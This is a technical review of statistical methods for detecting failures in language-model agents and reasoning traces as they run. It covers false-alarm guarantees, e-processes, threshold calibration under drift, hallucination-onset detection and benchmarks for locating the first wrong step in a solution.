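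Coarse scores can leave a monitor unable to raise any alarms within its false-alarm limit. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes monitors that sort each partial run into a small number of risk states. With a 10% false-alarm limit, 25 of 48 trained monitors raised no alarms on the test runs, including all 12 for WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. Successful calibration runs had reached the highest-risk state so often that raising an alarm there would have exceeded the limit. In an earlier version, rounding let tied scores past the threshold, which increased false alarms for several monitors.

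Neither guarantee limits the share of alarms that are false. Suppose 5% of runs fail, and the monitor catches half of them but also interrupts 10% of the successful runs. In 1,000 runs, it raises 25 correct alarms and 95 false ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that 97–99% of one monitor's alarms were correct, but 87% of the runs in that pool had failed, far more than in a realistic deployment.

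The limit also applies to an average over tasks. If a fifth of the successful runs come from hard tasks, a monitor could interrupt a quarter of those and none of the others, and its overall false-alarm rate would still be 5%.

### How E-valuator builds its score

The ranking argument works for any score, including a useless one, so the choice of score matters only for catching failures. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score based on the whole history of a verifier's outputs. Let S₁, …, S_t be the verifier scores so far, with density p₁ among successful runs and p₀ among unsuccessful ones. The evidence against the run is the ratio

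M_t = p₀(S₁, …, S_t) / p₁(S₁, …, S_t).

Sadhuka and colleagues estimate this ratio with classifiers. At each step *t*, they train a logistic regression to predict from the scores so far whether the run will succeed. Let g_t be its estimated probability of success and π the overall share of runs that succeed. Bayes' rule then gives

M_t = [(1 − g_t) / g_t] × [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success. The odds of failure are then 4 to 1, and multiplying by 0.6/0.4 gives M_t = 6, which means the score history is six times as probable among failing runs as among successful ones.

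Sadhuka and colleagues split the calibration runs at random into two halves and train the classifiers on one. For each successful run in the other half, they compute M_t at every step and record the maximum. They then use the binomial formula to choose which of these maxima becomes the threshold. The split is necessary because a classifier can fit its own training runs too closely, which would make their maxima unusually low.

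Stopping a run whenever a well-calibrated verifier gives it less than a 1% chance of success doesn't limit false alarms, as Sadhuka and colleagues show with a toy example. Suppose that out of 100,000 runs, 99,000 score 0.005 and 1,000 score 0.5, and that both scores are exactly right. The first group contains 495 successes and the second 500, so stopping every run that scores below 0.01 stops about half of the successful runs.

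### E-processes and Ville's inequality

If the ratio M_t were exact, it would provide a threshold without any calibration runs, because it would be an e-process. An e-process is a non-negative quantity whose average over successful runs is at most 1, whenever one chooses to stop. It is similar to the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets at each step that the run will fail, at odds that are fair for successful runs. On those runs, the gambler's wealth stays at one unit on average, and an e-process grows no faster. The exact ratio qualifies because, averaged over successful runs, each new score leaves it unchanged.

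Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns this into a limit on false alarms:

Pr[M_t ≥ 1/α at any step | the run succeeds] ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. If this happens with probability *q*, the average wealth at stopping is at least *q*/α. But that average can't exceed 1, so *q* is at most α. A threshold of 20 therefore limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs, however long the runs are and however often the monitor checks them. The exact ratio also grows faster on failing runs than any other e-process, measured by its average logarithm.

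Ville's rule doesn't guarantee the false-alarm limit when the ratio is estimated, because an estimated ratio may average more than 1 on successful runs. If the classifier made every ratio twice its true value, a threshold of 20 would act like a threshold of 10 and allow up to 10% false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a randomised version of the rule, which lowers the threshold at the final step, and its false alarms exceeded the chosen limit on four of six datasets. The order statistic avoids this problem because it is taken from the observed maxima of the estimated ratio, so the estimate doesn't need to be accurate.

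The test assumes that each run is of either the successful or the unsuccessful kind from the start, and it doesn't estimate when a run went wrong. If the steps are independent, M_t is the exponential of the sum in Wald's test. That sum doesn't reset as CUSUM's does, so a long healthy beginning could hide a later failure.

In principle the learned ratio can avoid that problem, because the unsuccessful runs in the calibration set include some that started well. If half of the failing runs look exactly like successful ones for 40 steps, then 40 such steps reduce M_t only to about one half, and a sharp decline afterwards can still raise an alarm. However, a logistic regression on 40 scores may not be able to learn this from a few hundred runs. Labelling by outcome also helps the threshold allow for recoverable errors, because a run that makes an error and recovers counts as successful.

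### E-valuator's results

Sadhuka and colleagues used six datasets, three of mathematics problems and three of general or medical questions. They tested two tool-using agents, Aviary and OctoTools, and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. The verifier for the agents was Claude Haiku 3.5, which estimated the probability of success after each tool call. The verifier for Claude Sonnet 4 was a process reward model, which is trained to score each reasoning step. These verifiers were fairly weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70.

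E-valuator kept the false-alarm rate below the limit on all six datasets. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several searches, a limit of 40% gave these results:

| Rule | False-alarm rate per run | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, uncalibrated threshold | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Raw verifier score, calibrated threshold | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Estimated ratio, randomised Ville rule | 0.41 | 0.84 |
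| E-valuator | 0.31 | 0.78 |

E-valuator's advantage over the calibrated raw score comes mostly from using the history, since both rules set their thresholds in the same way. But a monitor that interrupts 31% of successful runs would be unacceptable for most purposes, so the table is better evidence for the statistical method than for the usefulness of this monitor.

The token savings were modest. On the MATH dataset, stopping flagged runs cut token use by 16% and lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have saved about as many tokens and left accuracy at about 48%. The competing verifier rules did worse than random skipping, since they needed over 98% of the tokens to reach a similar accuracy. The best result Sadhuka and colleagues report on any dataset is keeping 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens, where random skipping would keep 80%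 of the accuracy.

Many of the alarms on MATH came after the first step. Sadhuka and colleagues take this as a sign that the first action matters for success. The verifier may instead have been detecting problems that were too hard for the model, in which case the monitor was predicting failure before its onset. The experiments can't separate these explanations because they label only the final answer.

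A few hundred calibration runs were enough for good results. With 100 labelled runs, the false-alarm limit still held on average, but the classifiers were noisier and recall varied more between random splits of the data.

### A single threshold on the latest score

A much simpler monitor looks only at the latest verifier score and raises an alarm the first time it falls below a threshold λ. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared this with E-valuator on the same verifier scores. They calibrated λ in two ways. The first is conformal risk control, which limits the average of a chosen loss. Here the loss is 1 if a successful output triggers an alarm and 0 otherwise. If R̂(λ) is the share of the *n* successful calibration outputs that trigger an alarm, the method takes the largest λ for which

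(n / (n + 1)) R̂(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For this loss, it gives the same threshold as the ranking argument. The second way computes an upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate and picks the largest λ that keeps this limit at or below α, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

Schirmer and colleagues monitored solutions to MATH problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. A newer process reward model scored each step. Both single-threshold monitors and the version of E-valuator with an order-statistic threshold stayed within their false-alarm limits. The version of E-valuator with a threshold of 1/α exceeded its limit on Mistral at targets of 5% and 10%, as one would expect when the ratio is only an estimate.

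E-valuator generally caught more of the wrong solutions, though its calibrated version caught about the same share as the single threshold with the confidence limit. The single thresholds raised alarms earlier, after about half of the solution, and were also earlier on two datasets of harmful conversations. E-valuator caught more than the single thresholds in one of these datasets but fewer in the other, where the verifier had been trained to judge individual tokens.

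Schirmer and colleagues define detection delay as the fraction of the output that the model has produced when the alarm comes, not the time since the onset. A monitor that responds immediately to an error 80% of the way through a solution has a delay of 0.8, while one that raises an alarm at 10%, long before the error, has a delay of 0.1. The average also leaves out missed failures. If the additional failures that E-valuator catches mostly become visible late, catching them increases its average delay even though it makes E-valuator a better monitor.

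The single threshold did much better here than the equivalent rule in Sadhuka and colleagues' experiments, probably because of the verifier. A strong verifier's latest score already summarises most of the history, while a weak verifier gives noisy scores, and a single bad score on a healthy run then forces the threshold down. This explanation is a guess, because neither study varied the verifier while keeping everything else fixed.

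Recall depends on the quality of the signal. For Mistral, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the lowest token log-probability in each step, which takes almost no extra compute because the model already calculates token probabilities. At a 30% false-alarm limit, recall fell from over 0.9 to about 0.5.

A constant threshold also doesn't account for normal changes in the score during a run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead uses a threshold for its robot monitor that follows the average score of successful runs at each step, with a margin based on the usual spread of those scores. This should help when the scores of successful runs rise or fall predictably. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps a constant threshold because new conditions can change a robot's speed, so step 30 of a new run may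 correspond to step 20 of the calibration runs. Language agents probably have the same problem, since their runs vary greatly in length.

### Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test handles monitors that have several settings or must satisfy more than one limit by testing a hypothesis about each candidate setting. For a threshold θ, the hypothesis is that the false-alarm rate exceeds α, and the operator tests it with a binomial test on successful runs that were not used to build the monitor. With 100 such runs, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the test rejects the hypothesis if at most four runs trigger an alarm.

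An operator who tested many thresholds separately would eventually approve a bad one by luck. The operator therefore tests them in an order fixed in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first one that fails. A bad threshold can be approved only if the first bad one in the list passes, which happens with probability at most δ. For a single threshold and a single limit, the result is essentially the same as E-valuator's order statistic. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure to calibrate a CUSUM alarm for agents that operate a desktop computer.

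The extra machinery is more useful when there are two limits to meet. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests each threshold of a robot monitor for both the false-alarm rate and the share of failures it doesn't flag by the time they occur. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, it picks the one that catches the most failures in time. If none passes, it reports that no acceptable threshold exists. This is useful because an operator who limits only false alarms can end up with a monitor that meets the limit by never raising an alarm.

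Calibrating a limit on missed failures requires failing runs, and a good agent produces few of them. If 10% of runs fail, collecting 59 failures takes about 590 runs.

### When the agent or the tasks change

All of these guarantees assume that new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. Xie considers this hard to justify for deployed language models, since users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback, and developers update the models. Xie suggests that when a change detector signals a new regime, the operator should suspend the old guarantee and build a new one. The monitor then has no valid limit until enough new runs have finished, which takes at least 59 successful runs for a 5% limit with 95% confidence.

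In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) took a rule for stopping long reasoning traces and calibrated its threshold on one model solving problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. When they applied the rule to other models and other problem sets without recalibrating, its trade-off between accuracy and token use became substantially worse.

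Their alternative needs no calibration runs. It tracks a signal such as how long the model's provisional answer has stayed the same, and bets that the signal will keep falling. The wealth after *t* readings is

E_t = ∏ (1 + λᵢφᵢ), with *i* running from 1 to *t*,

where φᵢ is 1 if the signal fell, −1 if it rose and 0 if it stayed the same. The stake λᵢ depends only on earlier readings and never exceeds one half. The rule gives up on the trace when the wealth reaches 1/α. At α = 5%, nine falling readings in a row are enough. A matching bet on a rising signal decides when to accept the current answer.

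Ville's inequality applies here without any estimated densities, but it limits the chance of a different mistake, stopping when the signal has no real tendency to fall. The signal may also fall in a trace on its way to the right answer, while the model reconsiders. Without a calibration set, α doesn't limit how often that leads to a false alarm, because nothing connects the limit to success or failure.

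### A monitor that keeps recalibrating

Another response to drift is to go on learning from each finished run. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, do this for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Their monitor, SFF, adjusts its threshold τ after every successful run:

τ ← τ + η(1[M > τ] − α).

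Here M is the run's highest score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bracketed term is 1 if there was a false alarm and 0 if not. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a successful run without one lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one successful run in ten triggers an alarm.

The rule's guarantee doesn't require exchangeable runs. After N successes, the threshold has moved by η times the difference between the number of false alarms and αN. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the threshold can't end up more than about 1 + η from where it started. The observed false-alarm rate is therefore within (1 + η)/(ηN) of α, which is 21/N for these settings. After 1,000 successes, the difference is at most about 0.02. After 100 it could be 0.21, so the guarantee means little early on. It also applies to the false-alarm rate over the monitor's whole history,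 not to the rate under each new set of conditions.

Jadhav and colleagues tested SFF in simulation while changing the lighting, the colour of objects, the camera position and the wear on the robot. With a target of 10%, SFF raised false alarms on 8.2% to 8.9% of successful runs, depending on the test suite. An earlier type of monitor with fixed limits raised them on 8.2% to 23.2%. But when the lighting and the objects changed together, SFF's false-alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%. Many more runs also failed, up to 78% in one suite. At that failure rate, a block of 60 runs contains only about 13 successes, which was probably too few for the threshold to adjust.

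Adjusting the threshold after failed runs as well would not have solved this, because correct alarms would then also raise the threshold. When Jadhav and colleagues tried it on one suite, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged 29% of failures, compared with 94% when it adjusted the threshold only after successful runs.

A new threshold can't help if the score no longer separates failing runs from successful ones. On recorded runs of real robots, an unchanged monitor had an AUROC of 0.62 on its original task and 0.54 after a switch to another task or another version of the robot's model. SFF also refits the last layer of its scoring network after every run, which raised the AUROC to 0.66 after the switch. But SFF was no better than the unchanged monitor in the first ten runs after a switch, and it was worse before any switch, with an AUROC of 0.56. These recordings provided no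 evidence about false alarms because each monitor had only five runs for calibration, too few for a 10% limit.

SFF also requires the outcome of each run, which can't be observed if a monitor stops the run early. If the run would have succeeded, nobody finds out that the alarm was false. Letting a random share of flagged runs continue can recover some of these outcomes. Jadhav and colleagues simulated this with half of the flagged runs continuing, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.02. But they hid the missing outcomes only from the scoring network and still used all outcomes to set the threshold, so they didn't test whether the false-alarm limit holds when alarms stop runs.

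## Experiments on text with a marked point of failure

A limit on false alarms doesn't show how soon a monitor responds to a real failure. To measure that, researchers need texts in which someone has labeled where the failure starts. Most of these labels mark false statements in ordinary prose or wrong steps in mathematical solutions.

### Hallucinations marked token by token

Itkin used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which human annotators marked every hallucinated passage. The test set has 2,700 texts averaging about 126 tokens, and 943 of them contain hallucinations. Each token has 33 features, including text statistics, log-probabilities from the model that wrote the text, and scores from a model that classifies whether one passage follows from another. The detectors use only the features up to the current token.

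Itkin describes the labels with a two-state Markov model, in which the chance that the next token is hallucinated depends only on whether the current one is. That chance is 0.44% after a faithful token and 90.7% after a hallucinated one, so the average hallucination lasts 1/(1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens. Letting the chance depend on earlier labels as well improved the fit by less than 0.35% for each added label.

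Itkin then set every detector's threshold so that the average run length to false alarm was 100 tokens. The linear classifier and the boosted trees (a large set of small decision trees) score each token separately. The recurrent network also uses information from earlier tokens, and its log-odds can either trigger an alarm directly or serve as input to a CUSUM.

| Detector | Average delay on caught onsets | Share of onsets caught |
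|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted trees | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, direct threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The censored delays, which include misses, are 56–66 tokens. An alarm before the onset also counts as a miss, which probably explains why the recurrent CUSUM caught more onsets (32%) when Itkin halved the number of false alarms.

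Even in these results, the false-alarm rate is far too high for most uses, since a detector with a rate of 1% per token could interrupt most clean texts of this length.

Itkin didn't include a random baseline, but we can estimate one. A detector that caught only 2% of onsets had an average delay of 80.6 tokens with misses counted, so about 80 tokens must remain after a typical onset. If the onset comes 50 to 70 tokens into the text, a monitor that alarms on a random 1% of tokens would catch roughly 30% of onsets, about 35 to 45 tokens late. Its average delay with misses counted would be roughly 55 to 70 tokens, depending on how much the texts vary in length.

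By this estimate, the linear classifier is barely better than the random monitor. The recurrent CUSUM does respond to hallucinations, since its alarms come much sooner after the onset, but it misses so many onsets that its overall delay is also close to the random monitor's.

### Where the speed-up comes from

The recurrent CUSUM is 19.3 tokens faster than the linear classifier on the onsets that each catches. Itkin split this gain by changing one part of the detector at a time:

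| Change | Tokens saved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier to boosted trees | 12.9 | 8.8 to 17.0 |
| Adding CUSUM to the boosted trees | 4.5 | 1.8 to 7.1 |
| Boosted trees to recurrent network, both with CUSUM | 1.9 | −1.0 to 4.7 |

About two thirds of the gain therefore comes from judging individual tokens better, and a smaller part comes from accumulating evidence. The last change is within noise. Retraining with five random seeds gave similar results, with accumulation saving 3.4 tokens and the recurrent network saving 0.9. The detectors catch different onsets, so some of the apparent speed-up could come from missing onsets that are slow to detect.

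Itkin also asked why the best detector remains so far from the theoretical limit of ln γ / D, and extended that formula to a CUSUM on any score. Let Y be the amount added to the total at each token before any reset to zero, and let ω be the positive number for which exp(ωY) averages 1 on faithful tokens. Then

delay ≈ ln γ / I, where I = ω × (the average of Y on hallucinated tokens).

I is the evidence per token that the detector uses. It can't exceed D, and it equals D only when the score is the log-likelihood ratio, up to a change of scale and an added constant. For the recurrent network, ω is 0.95 and Y averages 0.82 on hallucinated tokens, so I is 0.78. Itkin estimates D at 3.5, which is 4.5 times I.

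Recalibrating the network's confidence can't close this gap. Doubling every Y halves ω, so I stays the same. A more flexible recalibration, which could stretch parts of the scale by different amounts, raised I only to 0.87. Itkin also added a feature that compares the text with five new samples from the same model. This feature added an estimated 0.83 units of evidence per token, but the retrained detector was no faster.

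This seems to be because the features of faithful and hallucinated text differ mainly in spread. The shift in their averages accounts for only 0.40 of the estimated 3.5 units, and a CUSUM on a single score responds mostly to a shift in the average. A detector designed to pick up changes in spread caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the boosted trees at a similar delay, though only for text from open-weight models.

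### How much to trust the 1.3-token floor

With D = 3.5 and γ = 100, the delay bound is ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. There are several reasons to doubt that any detector could get close to this.

Itkin's estimate of D treats the 33 features as independent and normally distributed. If those assumptions were right, a CUSUM built on them should have come near the floor, but it took about 41 tokens. Another estimator, which doesn't assume normal distributions, gave D = 2.8 and a floor of 1.6 tokens. This makes the assumption of normality a less serious concern, but both calculations still treat successive tokens as independent evidence.

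Several of the features summarise a window of text, so neighbouring tokens partly repeat the same evidence. Itkin acknowledges that this makes the floor too optimistic. The recurrent network's scores on adjacent tokens have a correlation of 0.94. The formula for independent scores predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens for this detector, while the standard correction for correlation predicts 126. The observed delay was 11.5 tokens, so neither formula predicts it well.

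The bound also assumes that false alarms are very rare and that the change is permanent, but in Itkin's Markov model only about a third of hallucinations last longer than 11 tokens. Unless the hallucinations that the recurrent CUSUM detects are unusually long, many of its alarms come after the hallucination has ended.

All the estimates come from one collection of texts, and the analysis covers only the first hallucination in each text. The finding that better features matter more than better accumulation seems more likely to hold on other data than the 1.3-token figure does.

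### Why the first false token is the easiest to detect

Token probabilities seem to provide most of their evidence of a hallucination at its first token. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied RAGTruth texts by four open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They recomputed the models' predictions at each token and measured how well entropy and similar signals separate hallucinated tokens from faithful ones. The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a hallucination but only slightly above 0.5 for later ones.

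A likely explanation is that the model is uncertain when it picks a false detail but not when it continues from that detail. For example, a model that has not learned where someone was born may spread its probability across many cities. Once it has written "San", it may assign almost all of its probability to "Francisco". The median hallucination lasted only six to eight tokens, so later evidence has little time to build up.

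A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 can still miss most onsets and raise many false alarms. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 1% of faithful tokens catches only about 13% of first hallucinated tokens. At Itkin's onset rate, there are about 44 onsets per 10,000 faithful tokens. The detector would catch about 6 of them at the first token and raise 100 false alarms. Snel and Oh also found that the AUROC varied widely between texts.

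This pattern weakens the case for CUSUM, which works best when every failing step adds evidence. Itkin's features include more than token probabilities, and some probably stay informative for longer. That may be why accumulating evidence still saved a few tokens.

### Early errors in reasoning traces

Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Their judge marked a paragraph as invalid if it introduced an error that prevented the model from reaching the right answer. In 43.5% of the traces, only one paragraph was invalid. The later paragraphs often followed sensibly from the mistake, so a monitor that checks each paragraph against the preceding text may get only one good chance to catch the mistake.

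The finding that over 85% of onsets fall in the first 30% of the trace partly reflects how long the model continues after going wrong. Failed traces were much longer than successful ones, and most of the extra length came after the onset. An error at paragraph 15 is 30% of the way through a trace of 50 paragraphs but 60% of the way through one of 25. Relative position is still what matters for saving compute, since an immediate alarm at the 30% mark would avoid 70% of the text.

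Other evidence on timing is mixed. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that errors in the first reasoning step greatly reduce the chance of a correct answer. But *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that errors in olympiad-level solutions tend to appear in the middle, after a few correct steps. Those solutions came from much stronger models told to write finished proofs, so neither the models nor the texts are comparable with Zhu and colleagues'.

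Zhu and colleagues found that entropy jumps at the onset of failure, but it may not reliably detect failure because it can also be high in paragraphs without errors. In a separate test on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with the first wrong step marked (Zheng et al., 2024), token entropy separated wrong steps from correct ones with an AUROC of only 0.57.

### Hidden states at the first error

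Alvarez and Baheri (2026) ran that test in *Where Does Reasoning Break?* and also looked for a stronger signal in the model's internal activations. They averaged the activations within each step, which turns a solution into a path through a high-dimensional space. They then found the directions that best separate first errors from correct steps, and measured how far and how abruptly the path moves along them. In this analysis, 83.9% of first-error steps lay more than one standard deviation from the correct ones, compared with only 41.1% of later steps. The signal is therefore strongest at the onset, as it is with token probabilities.

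Alvarez and Baheri's first detector, the "teacher", uses the labels of the trace it is evaluating. It measures how far each step is from the average of that trace's correct steps. They present it as an upper bound on the available signal. It may overstate that signal, because each correct step contributes to the average it is measured against. If a trace has only one correct step, that step's distance is zero whatever its activations contain.

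The second detector, the "student", learns to imitate the teacher without labels. It reads the solution in both directions, so it can't run until the solution is finished. On ProcessBench, it had these results:

| Detector | AUROC over steps | Accuracy at finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, which needs the labels | 0.91 | 68.7% |
| Student | 0.75 | 34.4% |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.68 | 24.4% |
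| Attention-based score | 0.62 | 43.8% |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 46.3% |

The student was worse than token entropy at finding the first error here, although Alvarez and Baheri say that both their detectors beat the baselines on data like their training data. The student did better on three other datasets. The table also shows that AUROC over steps poorly predicts how well a detector locates an onset.

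The student also failed to transfer between models. Its AUROC was about 0.94 when it was trained and tested on the same model, but between 0.33 and 0.59 on other models. At 0.33, it usually ranked correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. Such a detector would probably have to be retrained after each model update.

### How well current models find the first wrong step

ProcessBench asks a verifier to name the first wrong step or to declare the whole solution correct. As *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains, its score is the harmonic mean

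F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where *a* is the accuracy on solutions with an error and *b* is the accuracy on fully correct ones. A verifier that approves everything has *a* = 0 and so scores zero. In the terms of a monitor, *a* is the share of failures caught with no delay at all, and 1 − *b* is the false-alarm rate per solution.

High scores on ProcessBench don't carry over to harder problems. For *Hard2Verify*, mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker verifiers approved nearly every step.

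GPT-5 scored highest of the 29 verifiers, at 69.7. This score and the plain average of its two accuracies, 70.6%, imply accuracies of about 79% and 63%. If the higher one is for correct solutions, GPT-5 wrongly rejected about 21% of them and found the exact first error in about 63% of the incorrect ones. GPT-5 is over a year old, and newer models may do better. But GPT-5 could read the whole solution before answering, which a live monitor can't do.

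Newer models show the same gap between judging steps and finding the first error on other kinds of material. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1% of steps correctly in 100 synthetic traces but found the first error in only 82.5%. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 81.6% on judging steps and 65.8% on finding the first error.

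*AgentProcessBench* suggests that the first error is harder to identify because errors spread through later steps. The verifier's own mistakes, compounding across steps, could also explain the gap. To find a first error at step *k*, a verifier that works step by step must judge all *k* steps correctly. If its judgements are independent, an accuracy of 94.1% per step gives an 83% chance of finding a first error at step 3, and 81.6% per step gives a 67% chance of finding one at step 2.

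The labels also follow different rules. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for logic and science, labels only the earliest error because it's often unclear whether a step that relies on a false result is itself wrong. *Hard2Verify* counts every such step as wrong. According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), the DeltaBench benchmark omits errors that the model may have corrected later. An alarm that correctly marks the onset under one rule could therefore count as false under another.

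### Errors that become visible later

Some errors look acceptable until the next step exposes them. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate two checks on a step. The incoming check tests whether the problem and the earlier steps support the step, and the outgoing check tests whether the step is a valid basis for the next one. Ordinary step-by-step verification uses only the incoming check.

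Wang and colleagues prove that two traces can pass and fail the incoming check at the same steps while the outgoing check exposes a problem at a different point in each, so no rule that uses only the incoming results can find that point in both traces. The proof applies to a verifier that has already reduced each step to "accept" or "reject". A stronger verifier might have rejected the faulty step immediately, especially in mathematics, where the validity of an inference doesn't depend on later steps.

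A live monitor can also use the outgoing check, but it has to wait for the next step. For errors that only this check reveals, the detection delay is at least one step, however low the alarm threshold is. Wang and colleagues' full method compares possible sources of the error across the whole trace, so it is better suited to diagnosing a finished solution than to interrupting one in progress.

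## Studies of reasoning traces scored only by the final answer

Labelling the steps of a reasoning trace takes a lot of expert time, but a program can check a final answer almost instantly. Most studies of reasoning traces therefore record only whether the final answer was right. Researchers compute a score from the first part of each trace, such as the first 256 tokens, and measure how well the score separates traces that end in a wrong answer from those that end in a right one.

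If the AUROC is well above 0.5, something in the opening of the trace predicts failure. But the result doesn't show when the error occurs. The model may make it in the opening or much later. The problem may also be one the model would get wrong on almost any attempt. In that case, there is no onset to detect, and a monitor could have given the same warning before the model wrote anything.

### How much of the prediction comes from the problem

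Some of these predictions come early in the trace. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.84 after only four reasoning tokens, using classifiers trained on a model's internal activations for competition mathematics. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), activations at the first reasoning step of Qwen2.5-3B gave 0.787, and those at the end of the trace gave 0.800, though on only 89 examples. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.77 to 0.88 from the first 20% of the trace for models of three sizes. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) instead uses a profile of the model's uncertainty, which predicts correctness fairly early. Over the full trace, it reaches 0.783 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

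Four tokens are almost too few to contain a reasoning error. The activations may simply reflect how hard the problem is. *Hidden Error Awareness* gives a more complicated explanation, describing the model as "knowing" from the first step whether its reasoning will succeed.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tested how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a model's answer is right. It predicted whether each of DeepSeek-R1's 192,315 answers to 91,573 problems was right from the model's success on its other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt. This predictor used neither the trace nor the question, and its AUROC was 0.873. On 64 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, with 256 attempts each by Llama-3.3-70B, it reached 0.917. The paper also reviews studies of internal activations, which report AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95.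 None of them compares its probe of the reasoning with a baseline that uses only the question.

For example, suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of each. A score that depends only on whether the problem is hard will rank a failed trace above a successful one when the failure is on a hard problem and the success is on an easy one. This is true of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs of one failed and one successful trace. Another 18% are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.90. Among attempts at the same problem, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

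Comparing attempts at the same problem is therefore a better test. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) computes the AUROC separately for each problem with at least one right and one wrong answer, then averages the results. This method needs many samples per problem, because models often get every attempt at a problem right or every attempt wrong. *Geometric Signatures* had three answers to each of 86 questions, and for most questions the three were all right or all wrong.

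In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that solution length and several measures of inconsistency between answers tracked difficulty even among problems the model solved. These signals can therefore be high when nothing has gone wrong. Token-level uncertainty tracked difficulty less closely, which is somewhat encouraging for monitors that use token probabilities.

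### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, asked whether reading more of a trace always makes failure easier to detect. At each token they computed five measures of uncertainty:

- the entropy
- the gap between the two most probable tokens
- the negative log-probability of the most probable token
- the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability
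- the share of candidates nearly tied with the most probable one

The mean and maximum of each measure over a prefix gave ten features, and a logistic regression used these to predict a wrong answer. The prefixes were the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. Thoria and colleagues scored each one by PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall. Its chance level is the failure rate. They then computed

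Δ(T) = PR-AUC(first *T* tokens) − PR-AUC(full trace).

If Δ is positive for some early prefix, the paper calls the failures committed, meaning that the model is stuck on a wrong line of reasoning and later tokens only add noise. If the full trace is best, the paper calls the pattern persistent uncertainty. The experiments covered models from five families, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on mathematics, science and coding problems.

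Gemma 4 31B on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench is the clearest committed case. Its PR-AUC fell from 0.43 with the first 256 tokens to 0.37 with the full trace. For Llama 3.1-8B on MATH-500, PR-AUC rose from 0.76 with the first 128 tokens to 0.82 with the full trace. Overall, 14 combinations of model and dataset were classed as committed and 9 as persistent.

Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of 23 settings, but this is much weaker evidence than it sounds. They predicted that Δ would be positive in committed settings, but they had classed those settings as committed because Δ was positive, so all 14 successes there were guaranteed. Among the persistent settings, Δ had the predicted sign in 6 of 9 and was very close to zero in the other three, but the classification favoured that result too. Their significance test isn't valid because it treats the 23 signs as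 independent coin flips.

The effect is also small. Averaged over the committed settings, the best early prefix beat the full trace by 0.013 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.020). This estimate is probably too high, because the best of several noisy prefixes will often beat the full trace by chance.

Later tokens can't remove the evidence in earlier ones, so if including them makes predictions worse, the cause is how the features combine the tokens. For example, an average over 2,000 tokens dilutes a burst of uncertainty in the first 200. A classifier given both early and full-trace features could keep the early signal. "Committed failure" may therefore describe where the useful evidence is without showing that the model made an irreversible choice there.

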